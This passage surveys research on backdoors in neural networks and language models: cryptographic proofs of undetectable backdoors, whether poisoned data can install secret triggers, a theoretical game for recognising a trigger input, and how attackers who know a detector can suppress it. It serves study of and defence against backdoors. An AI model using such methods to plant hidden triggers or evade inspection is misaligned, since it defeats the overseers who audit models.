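*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to pretrained image classifiers, including ResNet-18 and a vision transformer. On CIFAR-10, the attack worked more than 93 per cent of the time. Clean accuracy fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points across the models tested. Three existing detectors, which try to reconstruct triggers, had an average advantage of only 0.12.

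The proof only compares the backdoored model with versions of the original classifier that have random noise added to some of their weights. No efficient test can tell the two apart if sparse principal component analysis is hard. An inspector with the original weights would see that someone had changed them, but not whether the change contained a backdoor or only noise. A hub could therefore still reject a changed model presented as an exact copy. An inspector without the original might also notice the noise, since the proof doesn't compare the backdoored model with ordinary classifiers.

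Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, removed the limit on the inspector's computing power. Their result covers deep networks that meet three conditions:

- the first layer has fixed random weights and reduces the number of values;
- the later layers neither greatly magnify nor greatly shrink the differences between inputs;
- the inputs are whole numbers from a limited range.

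The first condition excludes networks whose first layer was trained in the usual way. The guarantee also depends on how much that layer compresses the input. If it reduces n numbers to m, the greatest possible advantage is roughly √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Reducing 10,000 numbers to 100 gives about 0.1, which is small but not negligible.

This backdoor lets the trainer change any input substantially while hardly changing the output, rather than sending inputs to a target class. It could make two very different images appear to match. An inspector with unlimited computing power could find such pairs by trying every possibility. But honestly trained networks of this kind contain them too, so finding one would not show that the trainer had planted a backdoor.

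Other researchers have used indistinguishability obfuscation to extend the 2022 work to some language models. This technique scrambles programs so that no efficient method can tell which of two equivalent programs a scrambled version came from. Bogdanov and colleagues consider the extension far from practical and point out that even its honest models must contain scrambled programs. None of these proofs covers a large language model trained in the usual way. Bajcsy, Bros and Coudron (2024) likewise say in *Interactive Simulations of Backdoors in Neural Networks* that the implications of cryptographic backdoors for large models in use are poorly understood.

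Where the proofs apply, they also limit trigger recovery because, as Khilar points out, anyone who recovers a candidate trigger can test it and so detect the backdoor.

### What poisoned data can install

The attackers in these proofs control the weights or the random numbers used to produce them, but many real attackers can only poison the training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that such attackers cannot install a trigger rule that only they can work out. The trigger rule determines which inputs set off the backdoor, such as those containing a phrase or written in a certain style.

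An attacker who poisons training data labels examples according to a rule, and training produces a model that follows the rule on new inputs. This training process is a way of learning the rule from examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples can run it and obtain a copy of the rule. If no efficient method can learn the rule, poisoning can't install it. A secret key doesn't help the attacker, because it can influence the model only through the labels.

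The copy is as accurate as the backdoor itself. Its error rate is at most

ε₁ × Pr[trigger] + ε₀ × Pr[no trigger]

where ε₁ is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor fails, and ε₀ is the share of other inputs that set it off by mistake. If these are 5 and 2 per cent and half the inputs contain the trigger, the copy is wrong at most 3.5 per cent of the time.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker fine-tuned each model to print a fixed sentence whenever an input satisfied the rule. The defender fine-tuned the same base model to recognise the rule from an equal number of labelled examples. For the first two rules below, each input was a list of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. The scores are accuracies on new inputs, where 0.5 is chance. The first two rows give the range across the four models, and the others give averages.

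| Trigger rule | Attacker's model | Defender's model |
|---|---|---|
| the number in one secret position is at least 512 | 0.86–0.94 | 0.85–0.93 |
| a secret calculation on all 16 numbers | 0.50–0.51 | 0.48–0.51 |
| sentence structure | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| writing style | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| statistical pattern of words | 0.90 | 0.88 |

The attacker and defender succeeded or failed together. With the secret calculation, the attacker's models memorised examples without learning the rule. They classified 82 to 87 per cent of their training examples correctly but did no better than chance on new ones.

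### How far this answers the proofs

Kaneko's result is compatible with the cryptographic proofs because it concerns a different attacker. It excludes anyone who edits the weights, tampers with the random numbers or designs the training inputs around a secret key. Someone who uploads a model to a public hub can do all of these things. Abbasi and colleagues note that edits to a finished model may leave no clear sign in the training data and can survive fine-tuning. Kaneko's result is therefore most relevant to organisations that train their own models on outside data. Someone inspecting a downloaded model usually can't know which kind of attacker to expect.

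The defender also needs labelled examples of triggered inputs, and anyone who has those already has good reason to suspect a backdoor. Kaneko tested whether a defender could get such examples from the model, using an existing trigger-reconstruction method to suggest inputs and checking which ones produced the payload. The trigger was a set of phrases that all had to appear. With one or two phrases, this worked as well as having the true labels. With three to eight, the defender needed about three times as many examples, and with ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The method was also given the payload, which an inspector normally would not know.

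The main limitation for weight inspection is that Kaneko's theorem covers only reconstruction, as Kaneko states. Learning a rule from examples is different from finding a backdoor in the weights, because a rule could be easy to learn and still leave no recognisable connection pattern. Khilar presents the token-level method as a practical instance of Kaneko's claim, but that method uses no labelled triggers. Its success shows that some ordinary fine-tuning leaves a detectable trace, which Kaneko's theorem doesn't guarantee.

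### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender an easier task than inspecting a model with no clue to the trigger. The defender sees a particular input and has to decide whether it is the trigger. The paper sets this up as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an ordinary function f that answers yes or no.
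2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* that gives a different answer on the trigger. It may differ from f on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with a probability of one half, and must say which.

The defender can examine the whole function. The attacker isn't allowed to choose the trigger, because if they could, nothing would distinguish the original function from the altered one.

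The result depends on how flexible the class of possible functions is, as measured by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs for which the class can produce every combination of yes and no answers. For example, rules of the form "yes if x is at least c" can give either answer to a single number, but none can answer yes to the smaller of two numbers and no to the larger, so their VC dimension is 1. Rules of the form "yes if x is between a and b" have a VC dimension of 2.

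If computing time is unlimited, the defender's best chance of winning is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC × ε))

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". The defender can win reliably only if ε is much smaller than 1/VC. A rare trigger therefore helps the defender here, although it makes ordinary testing harder.

In the winning strategy, the defender checks an input by collecting the suspect function's answers on other, random inputs and learning a new function from them. If the backdoor changes very few answers, the sample probably contains none of the changed ones, so the new function predicts the answer the original function would have given without the backdoor. The defender repeats this many times and flags the input if most of the new functions give a different answer from the suspect function.

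In the proof, the defender's chance of losing is at most about 15 × VC × ε, where VC is the VC dimension and ε is the fraction of answers the backdoor changes. With a VC dimension of 100, the bound is 0.15 per cent if the backdoor changes one answer in a million, and 15 per cent if it changes one in 10,000. Large networks can have much higher VC dimensions. With a dimension of a billion, the formula guarantees a loss rate below 1 per cent only if the backdoor changes fewer than one answer in 1.5 trillion.

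The strategy can also take an impractically long time. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists for any class of functions that an efficient method can learn. But if secure obfuscation is possible, no efficient defence works for all logic circuits of reasonable size. Large neural networks can represent such circuits, so under the same assumption, no efficient defence can work for every network.

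The paper considers ordinary training unlikely to produce such obfuscated networks. The attack fails if the defender knows the secret key used to build the backdoored function. In the talk *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, co-author Jacob Hilton suggests examining the training data and watching the model during training to see when a backdoor appears.

### Why decision trees are easier to defend

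A decision tree classifies an input through a series of yes-or-no tests. If the inputs are random strings of zeros and ones, the defender can recognise a trigger just by counting the tests.

Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and the backdoor may change at most one answer in 2^40 (about a trillion). The trigger reaches its leaf after b questions in the original tree and a questions in the backdoored one. At least one input in 2^(a+b) reaches both of those leaves, and every input that does gets a changed answer, so a + b must be at least 40.

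In the original tree, a random input has less than a 0.1 per cent chance of needing 20 or more questions, because each leaf that deep receives at most one input in 2^20. The trigger is random too, so b is almost certainly below 20 and a must be above 20. A defender who raises an alarm at 20 questions will be wrong less than once in 1,000 games.

This defence resembles the search for unusual paths inside a network, but it doesn't transfer easily to other structures. Christiano and colleagues describe a logical formula with a backdoor that changes the answer on exactly one input. On random inputs, every part of the formula receives each possible combination of signals at least one time in eight. Checking the parts one by one for rare combinations would therefore fail to detect the trigger when it was present.

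### Attackers who know the detector

An attacker needs to defeat only the tests in use, not every efficient test. Researchers acting as attackers have used their knowledge of a detector's weight statistic to suppress it while keeping the backdoor working, as Khilar acknowledges for the token-level method.

An attacker who knows about the detector can still use the ordinary attack, and will switch only to one that is harder to detect. A detection rate measured on attackers who don't know about the detector is therefore an upper bound on the rate against those who do. Most detection rates reported for weight-based methods come from attacks that weren't designed to evade the detector being tested, so they don't show how far the rate would fall against an informed attacker. The spare capacity of large models may give attackers more room to hide a backdoor.

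The false-positive rate should stay about the same, because the makers of clean models have no reason to change what they do. Take the earlier hub of 100,000 models, 100 of them with backdoors, and a detector that flags 9.7 per cent of clean models. If informed attackers reduced its detection rate from 91.4 to 20 per cent, the results would change as follows:

| | Unaware attackers | Informed attackers |
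|---|---|---|
| Backdoors found | 91 | 20 |
| False alarms | 9,690 | 9,690 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Backdoored share of models that pass | about 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 1,100 |

The 20 per cent is only an illustration. At that rate, passing the check would be weak evidence that a model has no backdoor, since 1 in 1,000 models on the hub had one before any screening.

Such a detector could still catch careless attackers and people who reuse old attack code. To estimate how well it works against informed attackers, testers have to attack it themselves, as Abbasi and colleagues recommend for defences generally. The lowest detection rate the testers measure is only an upper bound on the worst-case rate, because someone else may find a stronger attack.
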